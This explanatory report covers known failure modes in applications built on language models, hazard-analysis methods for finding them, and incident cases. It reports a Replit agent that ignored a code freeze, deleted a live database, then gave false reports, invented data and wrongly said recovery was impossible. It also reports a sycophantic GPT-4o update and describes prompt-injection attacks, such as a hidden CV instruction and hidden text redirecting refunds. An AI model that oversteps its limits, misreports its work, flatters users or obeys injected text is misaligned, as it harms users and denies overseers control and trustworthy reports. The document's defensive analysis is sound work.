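# Planning for known failure modes in applications built on large language models

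## How applications built on language models fail

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by producing a likely reply piece by piece, using patterns from the vast amount of writing it was trained on. A provider, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the model and offers it to others. An application team builds and runs a product that uses the model. The team may work for the provider or for another company, such as an insurer that pays the provider for each request.

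Most application teams use an existing model without retraining it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 agents in live or pilot use. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. In 70% of cases, the developers relied on written instructions to an off-the-shelf model rather than retraining it. Of the 20 development teams the researchers also interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose inner workings only the provider can inspect. The sample overrepresents the researchers' own professional networks and dates from 2025, so the percentages are a rough guide.

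### One request, step by step

Anthropic's guide *Customer support agent* shows developers how to build a chat assistant for Acme, a fictional car insurer. A customer might ask the assistant for a quote on her new electric car.

Before her question reaches the model, the application team's software adds the company's instructions: a name for the assistant, a description of Acme's products and opening hours, five sample exchanges and a short list of rules, including one that forbids unauthorised promises. The application team writes all of this in ordinary English and can change it at any time. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) compares such instructions to a program's source code and links faults in them to problems ranging from bad formatting to misinformation and security breaches.

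An insurer may have too many policy documents to fit sensibly into one request. The software then searches a store of them and adds the passages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The application team chooses what goes into the store, keeps it current and decides which files each user may search.

The whole bundle then goes to the model. The provider controls the model's training, its built-in safety measures and any later retuning. The application team can only choose among the models on offer.

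To get a price, the model writes a request in a fixed format to run the quote function with the vehicle's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age. The application team's code, not the model, reads the request, calculates the premium and returns the figure, which the model then puts into a sentence. In Anthropic's sample code, a request for any other function stops with an error, so Acme's assistant cannot cancel a policy, however a customer words the demand. Adding a cancellation tool would remove that protection, and the guide mentions cancelling orders as a possible use.

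Output checks come next, between the model and the customer's screen. The application team is also responsible for these, although a provider may run its own filters. Anthropic describes its model as resilient to misuse but still recommends checking answers against company policy, removing personal data and screening for unauthorised commitments. The sample code contains no such check, so a team that copied it unchanged would send the customer whatever the model wrote.

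Neither side controls what the customer sends. She may be mistaken, dishonest or in distress, or she may paste in a document that someone else wrote. The application team can only decide what the system does with her message, including when a member of staff takes over.

Industry guidance splits responsibility along similar lines. Microsoft generally places security duties on whoever performs the task. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, works through a case in which an attacker tricks a customer chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database:

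- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to the trick and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for isolating its clients from one another.
- The application developer answers for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The company that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying the data and for having an incident plan.

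The last two make up the application team. CoSAI wants one accountable party for each component. But its table marks retrieved documents as "shared" when a team builds on a managed platform, so the parties could still blame each other, which the framework is meant to end.

### Failure modes, hazards, incidents and safeguards

Suppose Acme's assistant tells the customer that her policy pays for a rental car while her own is under repair, but that cover is an optional extra she has not bought. Inventing a company policy is a failure mode, a recognisable way in which a system goes wrong. A failure mode is known if someone publicly documented it for the same kind of system before the launch in question. This one is documented for customer service assistants. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy.

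A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. For example, Acme's document store might lack the page on optional extras, and the system might have no check on answers about cover. That hazard could exist for months before anyone asks about rental cars. An incident is an event in which a failure harmed someone or nearly did. An incident occurs if the customer rents a car because of the wrong answer and Acme refuses to pay the bill. It is also an incident if a supervisor spots the wrong answer in the transcript and calls her before she rents the car.

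The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a different definition, under which an AI incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The supervisor's phone call would therefore move the case from one category to the other, and two databases could record the same event differently.

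A safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. Acme's team could add application-level safeguards, such as comparing every statement about cover with the policy document before the customer sees it, or sending all such questions to staff. Provider-level safeguards include training that makes a model more likely to output "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and filters on the provider's own service. Residual risk is the risk that remains with every safeguard in place.

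### The main known failure modes

OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation, publishes the best-known public list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which reached its third edition in August. According to SC Media, prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, and misinformation is seventh. The list covers security risks, so it has no separate entry for some failures that matter just as much to a customer service team, such as a missed hand-over to a human.

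Fabrication, which much of the literature calls hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A customer has no reason to doubt an invented policy, because it reads like a real one.

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly follows instructions contained in a document, web page or message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's system to approve them for interview.

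An application can leak private data even if its model is safe. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a user may retrieve documents they should not be able to see. Training a model not to repeat memorised text does not prevent this if the search has loose access rights.

Models also tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If a customer insists that an employee already promised her a rental car, the model may confirm the promise even though no one made it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes this to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

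Harmful advice to a vulnerable person is harder to test for because the harm depends on the reader as much as on the text. Tips on eating less are ordinary for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and the application often has no way to detect whether a user has one.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something nobody meant it to do, such as deleting files when its task was to sort them. OWASP calls this excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

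An assistant can also fail to hand a conversation over to a human when the case needs one. In a guide, Anthropic suggests that 95% of the conversations that need a person should reach one, which still leaves one in twenty with the chatbot. It also suggests that the chatbot should resolve 70–80% of inquiries without staff. A team that pushes too hard to meet the second target will miss the first, because the chatbot will keep conversations that need a person.

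Silent technical faults are ordinary software errors that raise no usable alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant system that Wu designed and operates. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The model turned the error text into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the user received it as a routine digest while every automated test still passed. The faults stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. Wu studied a single system and included only failures with a silent phase, so these figures describe how such faults behave but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

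### Which failures start in the model

The division between model and system matters because an application team can repair only one side of it. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, offers a scheme of fifteen failure modes in three groups of five:

- Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when its instructions are sound. They are fabrication, self-contradiction, looping or stalled plans, overconfidence, and ignoring the limits of the task.
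- Input and context failures arise in what the model receives. They are ambiguous prompts, prompt injection, lost context, unfamiliar subject matter and conflicting instructions.
- System and operational failures arise in the surrounding software. They are wrong tool calls, broken external tools, breakdowns between cooperating agents, breaches of business rules, and quality lost to cost-cutting.

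Vinay assembled the scheme from earlier literature and did not count failures, so the list does not show how common each mode is. The paper's summary includes version drift among the fifteen modes, but the list itself omits it, and the paper discusses it later as a deployment problem. Version drift occurs when a provider's update changes a product's behaviour without any change by the application team.

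| Known failure mode | Where it mainly arises | Nearest group in Vinay's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Model | Reasoning |
| Prompt injection | Model, with damage set by the system | Input and context |
| Leaking private data | System, through access rights; sometimes the model | No separate mode; a possible result of prompt injection |
| Agreeing with the user against the facts | Model | None |
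| Harmful advice to a vulnerable person | Both | None |
| Agent exceeding its authority | System, through permissions; the model makes the wrong move | No separate mode; closest to ignoring task limits |
| Failing to hand over to a human | Both: the system needs a route to staff, and the model must recognise the case | None |
| Silent technical fault | System | System and operational |

Fabrication has the best-developed theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the first stage of training, in which a model learns the general distribution of text. They turn the model into a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then test this judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

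error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which the researchers argue is small after this stage. A model that generated few errors could be used to tell valid statements from errors, so where they can't be told apart reliably, the model must generate errors. This happens with birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date and every right answer has 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

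Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Test designers can fix this part of the problem by changing the scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will fabricate on some possible inputs, but also evidence that larger models can judge fairly well, on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, how likely they are to be right. An application team cannot change the training or the scoring, but it can give the model the right document and check the answer against it.

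Prompt injection also starts in the model, but the design of the system around it determines how much damage it does. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by passing the user's input separately so that the database can never run it as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because instructions and data are both text from which the model predicts what comes next. In Acme's sample code, for example, most of the company's instructions are in the same list of messages as the customer's words, under the same label. David C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and restricting what the system can do. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

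Some false statements that look like the model's fault are caused by its input. In four of Wu's 22 incidents, the model produced confident falsehoods after the software fed it polluted material, such as error logs or stale alerts. Wu concludes that the model was behaving as trained and that the remedy was to clean its input. That is persuasive about the cause, although a model that recognised an error page would have helped too. The practical difficulty for the application team is that the customer sees a fluent, wrong statement whatever the cause.

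A team preparing a launch can read about all of these failure modes in advance. How useful that knowledge is depends on whether the team can foresee which failures its own product will have, whether the history of earlier incidents helps it do so, and whether the safeguards it adds will stay necessary as providers improve their own.

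## Engineering methods for finding failures before launch

A team cannot tell from a public list of failure modes which ones its own product will have. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades in factories, aircraft and hospitals, and two of their methods suit applications built on language models. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team examines the product part by part, while in system-theoretic process analysis it goes decision by decision. The premortem, a simpler procedure from psychology, requires only a meeting.

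For example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances might plan a chat assistant that can issue refunds. The assistant looks up the customer's order, searches the returns policy and decides whether the shop owes her money. It can refund up to $200 by calling a refund function. Staff approve anything larger and take over conversations that the assistant passes to them. They can also issue refunds when a customer phones. The returns manager sets the rules and can add temporary exceptions, for instance when a manufacturer recalls a kettle.

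### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in military and industrial engineering, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps. People from different jobs draw the process as a flowchart. For each step they list what could go wrong, why it might happen and what would follow. They then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales:

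- Severity is how bad the result would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection is how hard it would be to notice the failure in time. A 10 means that it would almost certainly slip through, so high scores are bad on every scale.

Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team usually deals with the highest numbers first.

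The shop's team can start from published lists of failure modes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) has a table of twelve, with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, has an entry for actions taken without sufficient confirmation, such as spending money. The scores below are invented, but a real team's first scores would also be largely guesswork.

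| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Finds last year's returns policy | Nobody removed the old page | Customer hears that she has 60 days to return a blender, when she has 30 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Hand-over | Assistant keeps a case that needs a person | Customer never asks for one in plain words | A billing dispute goes round in circles | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
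| Model | Invents an exception to the policy | Fabrication | Shop has to honour the promise or dispute it | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Refund function | Pays a card that was not used for the purchase | Instruction hidden in pasted text | A thief collects the refund | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Refund function | Times out | Payment service is slow | Customer has to ask again | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The two refund-function failures both score 54, although one is theft (9 × 2 × 3) and the other is a nuisance (3 × 6 × 3). A team working down from the highest score would leave both until last.

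The scores are only rankings, so their product has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues also point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and that some, such as 60 and 72, can each arise in 24 ways. The effect of a small disagreement depends on which score is in dispute. In the theft row, one more point of severity raises the product from 54 to 60, while one more point of occurrence, the score the team knows least about before launch, raises it to 81.

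Car industry bodies in the United States and Germany introduced an alternative in 2019. Their Action Priority table sorts each combination of scores into high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity and least to detection. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the table with the older method on 63 failure modes in radiotherapy, which nine physicists from different cancer centres had scored. The older method counted a failure as high-risk if the product of its scores was in the top quarter or its severity was at least 8. In the main comparison, the older method picked out 30 failures and the table picked out seven of those 30.

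Rangel and colleagues found the table quicker to use. They also judged it less sensitive to disagreement between scorers, but their own counts fit that claim badly. Switching from the physicists' average scores to the worst score anyone gave raised the number of failures picked out from 8 to 38 with the table, compared with 24 to 30 with the older method. In the main comparison, the table also left out a collision with the patient that had a severity of 9, because selection still depends on the other scores as well as severity.

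A simpler rule is to act on any failure that scores high on at least one scale, as hospital pharmacists in Sri Lanka did in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*. The shop could require a safeguard before launch for every failure with a severity of 8 or more, however low the product of its scores. This would move theft from the bottom of the list to the top.

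### Do separate teams reach the same scores?

The published comparisons of separate teams' failure analyses come from hospitals, so they apply to software teams only by analogy. In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Their flowcharts had similar main steps and each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams' scores differed markedly.

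Shebl and colleagues then checked the teams' work against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The 59% success rate is only a rough guide, because hospital staff do not report every incident and 22 is a small number.

Teams seem to agree better when they score a ready-made list. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* compared two groups with different amounts of training and found statistically significant differences in only 5% of risk priority numbers. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the groups agreed, and individuals' scores can still differ widely. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British cancer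 centre individually scored 34 failure modes before meeting. For half of these, at least one of the scores varied by more than five points. Rangel's physicists disagreed most about detection, even after discussion, which is understandable because each centre has its own equipment and routines.

A team should not copy scores from another company's table. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* reproduces the scores from earlier studies where they exist but warns readers not to use them for any analysis, because the scales and definitions varied too much between studies.

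Defenders of FMEA reply that the discussion matters more than the number. Some evidence supports this. The British centre's meeting removed two failure modes from the list and added four. At a community cancer practice described in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, the scores depended on who attended each weekly session, but the sessions still revealed failures staff had not known about. The practice then introduced a clearer hand-off between nurses and the front desk. If the discussion is the useful part, a team can list and discuss failure modes without multiplying the scores.

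The discussion also takes time that people may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others fell through because the participants were too busy. The shop would do better to finish an analysis of the refund function than to start one on the whole website.

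### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA is weakest where harm comes from parts that each work properly. In an example from Pan, Hong and Xie, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studies how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agents.

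One of the methods they chose instead was system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, divides the work into four stages:

1. Decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or a model. The drawing shows the orders that each controller can give and the information that comes back.
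3. Take each order in turn and ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrongly given, mistimed, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. Work out why each of those unsafe cases might happen.

*RL-STPA* (2026) counts a fifth step, in which the analysts write requirements that would prevent the unsafe cases.

The shop's main loss would be money paid to people who are not owed it. In the drawing, the returns manager controls the rules, and the assistant and the phone staff both control the refund function, which instructs the payment company. Information comes back through the order record, which the payment company updates overnight. The team can now ask the four questions about two of these instructions.

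| Question | Assistant issues a refund | Returns manager adds a recall exception |
|---|---|---|
| Missing? | Customer returns a blender and never gets her money | Owner of a dangerous kettle cannot get a refund |
| Wrongly given? | Assistant refunds an order that phone staff refunded that morning | Exception covers every kettle in the shop |
| Mistimed? | Money goes out before the warehouse opens the parcel | Exception starts a week after the recall |
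| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | Does not apply, because a refund is a single payment | Exception stays in force after the recall ends |

Two hazards emerge that are missing from the FMEA table. The first is that staff and the assistant can both refund the same order. Suppose a customer phones at nine and a member of staff refunds her. The record will not show that refund until the next day, so when she asks the assistant about the order at noon, it applies the policy correctly and refunds her again. She may be asking in good faith because she has not seen the money arrive.

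The other hazard is an exception that stays in force after it should have ended. The returns manager can add exceptions, but nobody is responsible for ending them, so the assistant keeps refunding kettles long after the recall. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap when they analysed what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. They could identify someone with authority to widen a deployment temporarily, but no one with authority to narrow it.

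An FMEA team could have thought of either hazard, but a list of parts would not have prompted them to, because the assistant, the refund function and the order record all work as intended.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied an adapted form of STPA to a product much like the shop's: a calendar assistant that can read events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells her colleagues why. There is no attacker, and every tool works. The researchers turn such findings into four kinds of rule, which software outside the model enforces. For the refund assistant, they might be:

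- Block any refund to a card that the customer did not pay with.
- Require every refund to mark the order as paid immediately.
- Allow refunds of up to $200 once the warehouse has logged the return.
- Ask staff to confirm anything larger.

The rule about marking orders would prevent the double refund if it also applied to the phone staff. Doshi and colleagues reserve confirmation requests for doubtful or high-stakes cases, because people who see too many stop paying attention to them. They tested their approach on a mathematical model of the assistant. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a set length and found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules in a real product.

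Mylius applied STPA to a research agent that works inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. The analysis found both technical and organisational faults. In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown to finish a commercial project, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. It is less clear how much STPA contributed to these findings, because Mylius compared them with a published outline of a safety argument that was never meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

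Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on an existing service. They found defects that, had they been caught earlier, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for a small team, although it depends on a judgement about what earlier discovery would have changed.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, turned STPA on an application built on a language model, namely their own tool for drafting STPA reports. The hazards they found would be familiar to many application teams:

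- Nobody logs a call to the model.
- The model version changes silently between two results.
- The tool's governing instructions change between runs.
- A report goes out by email despite failed checks.
- Someone tampers with the input and so steers the analysis.

Nearly the whole list applies to the shop if the report is replaced with a refund. For example, a refund could go out after a failed check, or the provider could change the model without the team noticing. The researchers repeated the exercise on a code-review assistant. The model derived the same eight safety principles from a description that did not mention logging, version changes or prompt injection.

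A tool like this could save the shop's team weeks of tedious work, but its output depends heavily on the choice of model. When four models analysed the same description under the same settings, two listed 48 unsafe actions, one listed 128 and one listed 248. All four are now well behind the best available, so the gap may have changed. More importantly, no safety engineers have independently scored the results, so it is unknown whether the longest list was thorough or padded.

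### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why, rather than asking what might go wrong. The leader might say that it is the end of January and that the shop withdrew its assistant yesterday, after launching it in November. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they run out, choose the reasons they can do something about and change the plan.

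Having participants write on their own stops the most senior person's theory from steering the discussion. Treating the failure as a fact makes it easier for a junior employee to criticise the plan without seeming disloyal. The meeting should include people who will be affected by the product as well as those who built it.

A phone agent might write that members of a bargain-hunting forum discovered they could get a refund without returning the item by using the words "arrived cracked". The head of customer service might write that the company laid off half the phone staff in October, so cases that the assistant handed over waited four days. A developer might write that the provider updated the model before Christmas and refunds doubled, but nobody noticed because the team was watching customer satisfaction, which went up.

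Neither the parts list nor the control drawing included the forum or the job cuts, but a premortem doesn't require the team to consider the refund function. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether premortems improve foresight. A premortem takes about an hour, so the shop could hold one after the other two analyses to look for reasons for failure that the team hadn't yet found.

### Turning findings into release conditions

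The team may forget its findings unless someone ties them to the launch decision by making them release conditions. A release condition is a test result or design feature that must be in place before launch. It needs a named owner, a test, a fallback for when the safeguard fails and a way to switch the feature off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage. The fallback and the switch are recovery controls, and the test shows whether prevention works.

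| Finding | Condition and test | Owner | Fallback | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a thief's card (FMEA) | The refund function accepts only an order number and pays the original card. Testers hide instructions in pasted text and fail to redirect a payment. | Payments engineer | Staff issue refunds by phone | Withdraw the assistant's access to refunds |
| Old returns policy (FMEA) | The document store holds one dated policy. Test questions about deadlines get the current answer. | Returns manager | Assistant links to the policy page | Turn off policy answers |
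| Two refunds for one order (STPA) | Every refund locks the order at once. Testers ask for the same refund by chat and by phone, and only one payment goes out. | Payments engineer | Second request goes to staff | Withdraw the assistant's access to refunds |
| Expired exception (STPA) | Software ends each exception on a set date. Testers ask for a refund the day after and do not get one. | Returns manager | Staff decide the case | One setting cancels all exceptions |
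| Unnoticed model update (premortem) | An alert goes off when daily refunds exceed the forecast by half. Testers trigger it with dummy refunds. | Developer on call | Staff approve every refund | Withdraw the assistant's access to refunds |

The owner needs the authority to act. In Mylius's delayed-shutdown scenario, people knew about the problem but could not act on it. The shop's payments engineer should have permission in writing to withdraw the assistant's access without asking the sales director, even on a Friday night in December.

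Someone should also use the switch before launch and check that refunds stop. In another of Mylius's scenarios, a command to wipe an agent's memory fails due to a bug, and nobody finds out because nothing confirms the result.

Even a working switch can be triggered too late. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with agents' actions. If the shop's assistant wrongly issued a $200 refund every two seconds, it would pay out $180,000 in half an hour. A daily cap on total refunds, enforced by the payment software, would limit the loss before anyone had read an alert.

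The team must also decide in advance which alarms need a person's attention. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA for this purpose, sorting failures into four levels of severity. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, and a critical one goes to a person before anyone relies on the result. Staff check marginal failures by periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones.

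In a test that used artificial documents on an early-stage auditing system, the method sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the difference. The shop should therefore confirm that its parts exchange the right data before it relies on tests of the assistant's answers.

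Pan, Hong and Xie argue that test evidence applies only to the exact configuration that the team tested, so passing a release condition once is not enough. After a change to the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, the team has to repeat the tests on whatever the change affects. For the shop, these changes include updates that the provider makes on its own schedule.

### Why a finished analysis can still miss something

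All of these methods depend on what the team already knows or can imagine. FMEA assumes the list of parts is complete and that examining them one at a time will reveal most of the danger. STPA assumes the diagram matches how people really work, including the shortcuts they take when busy. A premortem assumes somebody in the room can think of the failure.

Software can guarantee that a table has no gaps, but only for the controllers that someone enters. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a slot for every combination of controller, order and question, and in one analysis of the tool itself, the model filled all 156 slots. If the shop's team forgets that phone staff can issue refunds, the table will omit the double refund and still look complete.

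The two hospital teams' results give a rough estimate of how much an analysis can miss. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or 147. The teams found 83 between them, which would leave 64 that neither listed. Some failures are easier to find than others, which makes this estimate too low, but the teams may also have described the same failure in different words, which would make it too high.

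STPA has the same problem. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. For a high-stakes feature, a second team working separately is probably more useful than another round of scoring by the first. Some failures will still reach customers, so the shop also needs protections, such as the daily cap on refunds, that work even when nobody predicted the cause.

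## Case reports of failures that were known in advance

In most of the cases below, somebody had already described the problem in public, so foreseeing the failure took little imagination. The evidence comes from a tribunal decision, press reports, and accounts by the companies and customers involved. Unlike the tribunal, the companies and customers had money or a reputation at stake.

### Air Canada's refund rule

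Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel.

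Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to return, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt did not accept a $200 coupon.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available on another page. Rivers replied that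 customers should not have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the fares and the rest for interest and fees.

The decision does not show that a language model fabricated the answer, although people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee might have typed the wrong rule into an older, scripted system. It is therefore impossible to tell whether this failure was already known for that kind of chatbot.

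Air Canada could have found the contradiction by comparing the chatbot's answers about fares with its own policy page, whether a model or an employee had caused it. The decision contains no evidence that the airline did this, or that it tested the chatbot at all.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the product, so it was both the model provider and the application team when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

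Researchers at Anthropic had already reported sycophancy in language models in December 2022. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

The likely cause was a change in training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

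OpenAI had tested the update in four ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests had the power to block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff talked to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
- A small number of ordinary users tried it and seemed to like it.

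None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor way to settle the question, because people can like a model for flattering them. The same bias had probably helped cause the problem in training. A team that trains on user approval therefore needs at least one test that doesn't depend on approval, such as asking the model to assess a bad business plan and checking whether it points out the flaws.

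OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first review, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach a great many people, though it is unknown how many were harmed.

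OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, having released this one without proactively telling users. It made these promises within a week of the rollback, so the review is evidence only of what the company intended.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about 100 hours building an app through Replit. Replit is a service whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary English, a practice known as vibe coding. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's website called the service "the safest place for vibe coding".

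On 17 July, the agent deleted the app's live production database, even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", under which it was to change nothing. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports the loss of records for more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The freeze was an instruction to the model, not a restriction in the software. Lemkin also had reason to doubt it would hold. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces the post announcing the deletion, which described Replit as "constantly ignoring code freezes". OWASP's list of security risks had included excessive agency since its first edition in 2023.

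The agent then produced false reports, invented user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). But Replit already offered a rollback feature that restored an earlier version of an app, including its database. The Stack found the feature in Replit's introductory documentation (*Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*). Replit recovered the data, according to an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin still lost time and some confidence in the product.

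Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. By 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the company was introducing separate databases for development and live use, so that an agent could experiment without touching live data. The change began as a trial for new apps. In *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, Replit also announced plans for a chat-only mode, in which the agent could discuss a project with the user but not edit anything.

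It is unclear what Replit had tested before launch or how far it had foreseen the problem. In an undated post, Replit lists separating databases among several security improvements. If it wrote that post before July 2025, it had recognised the hazard but not yet removed it for this user.

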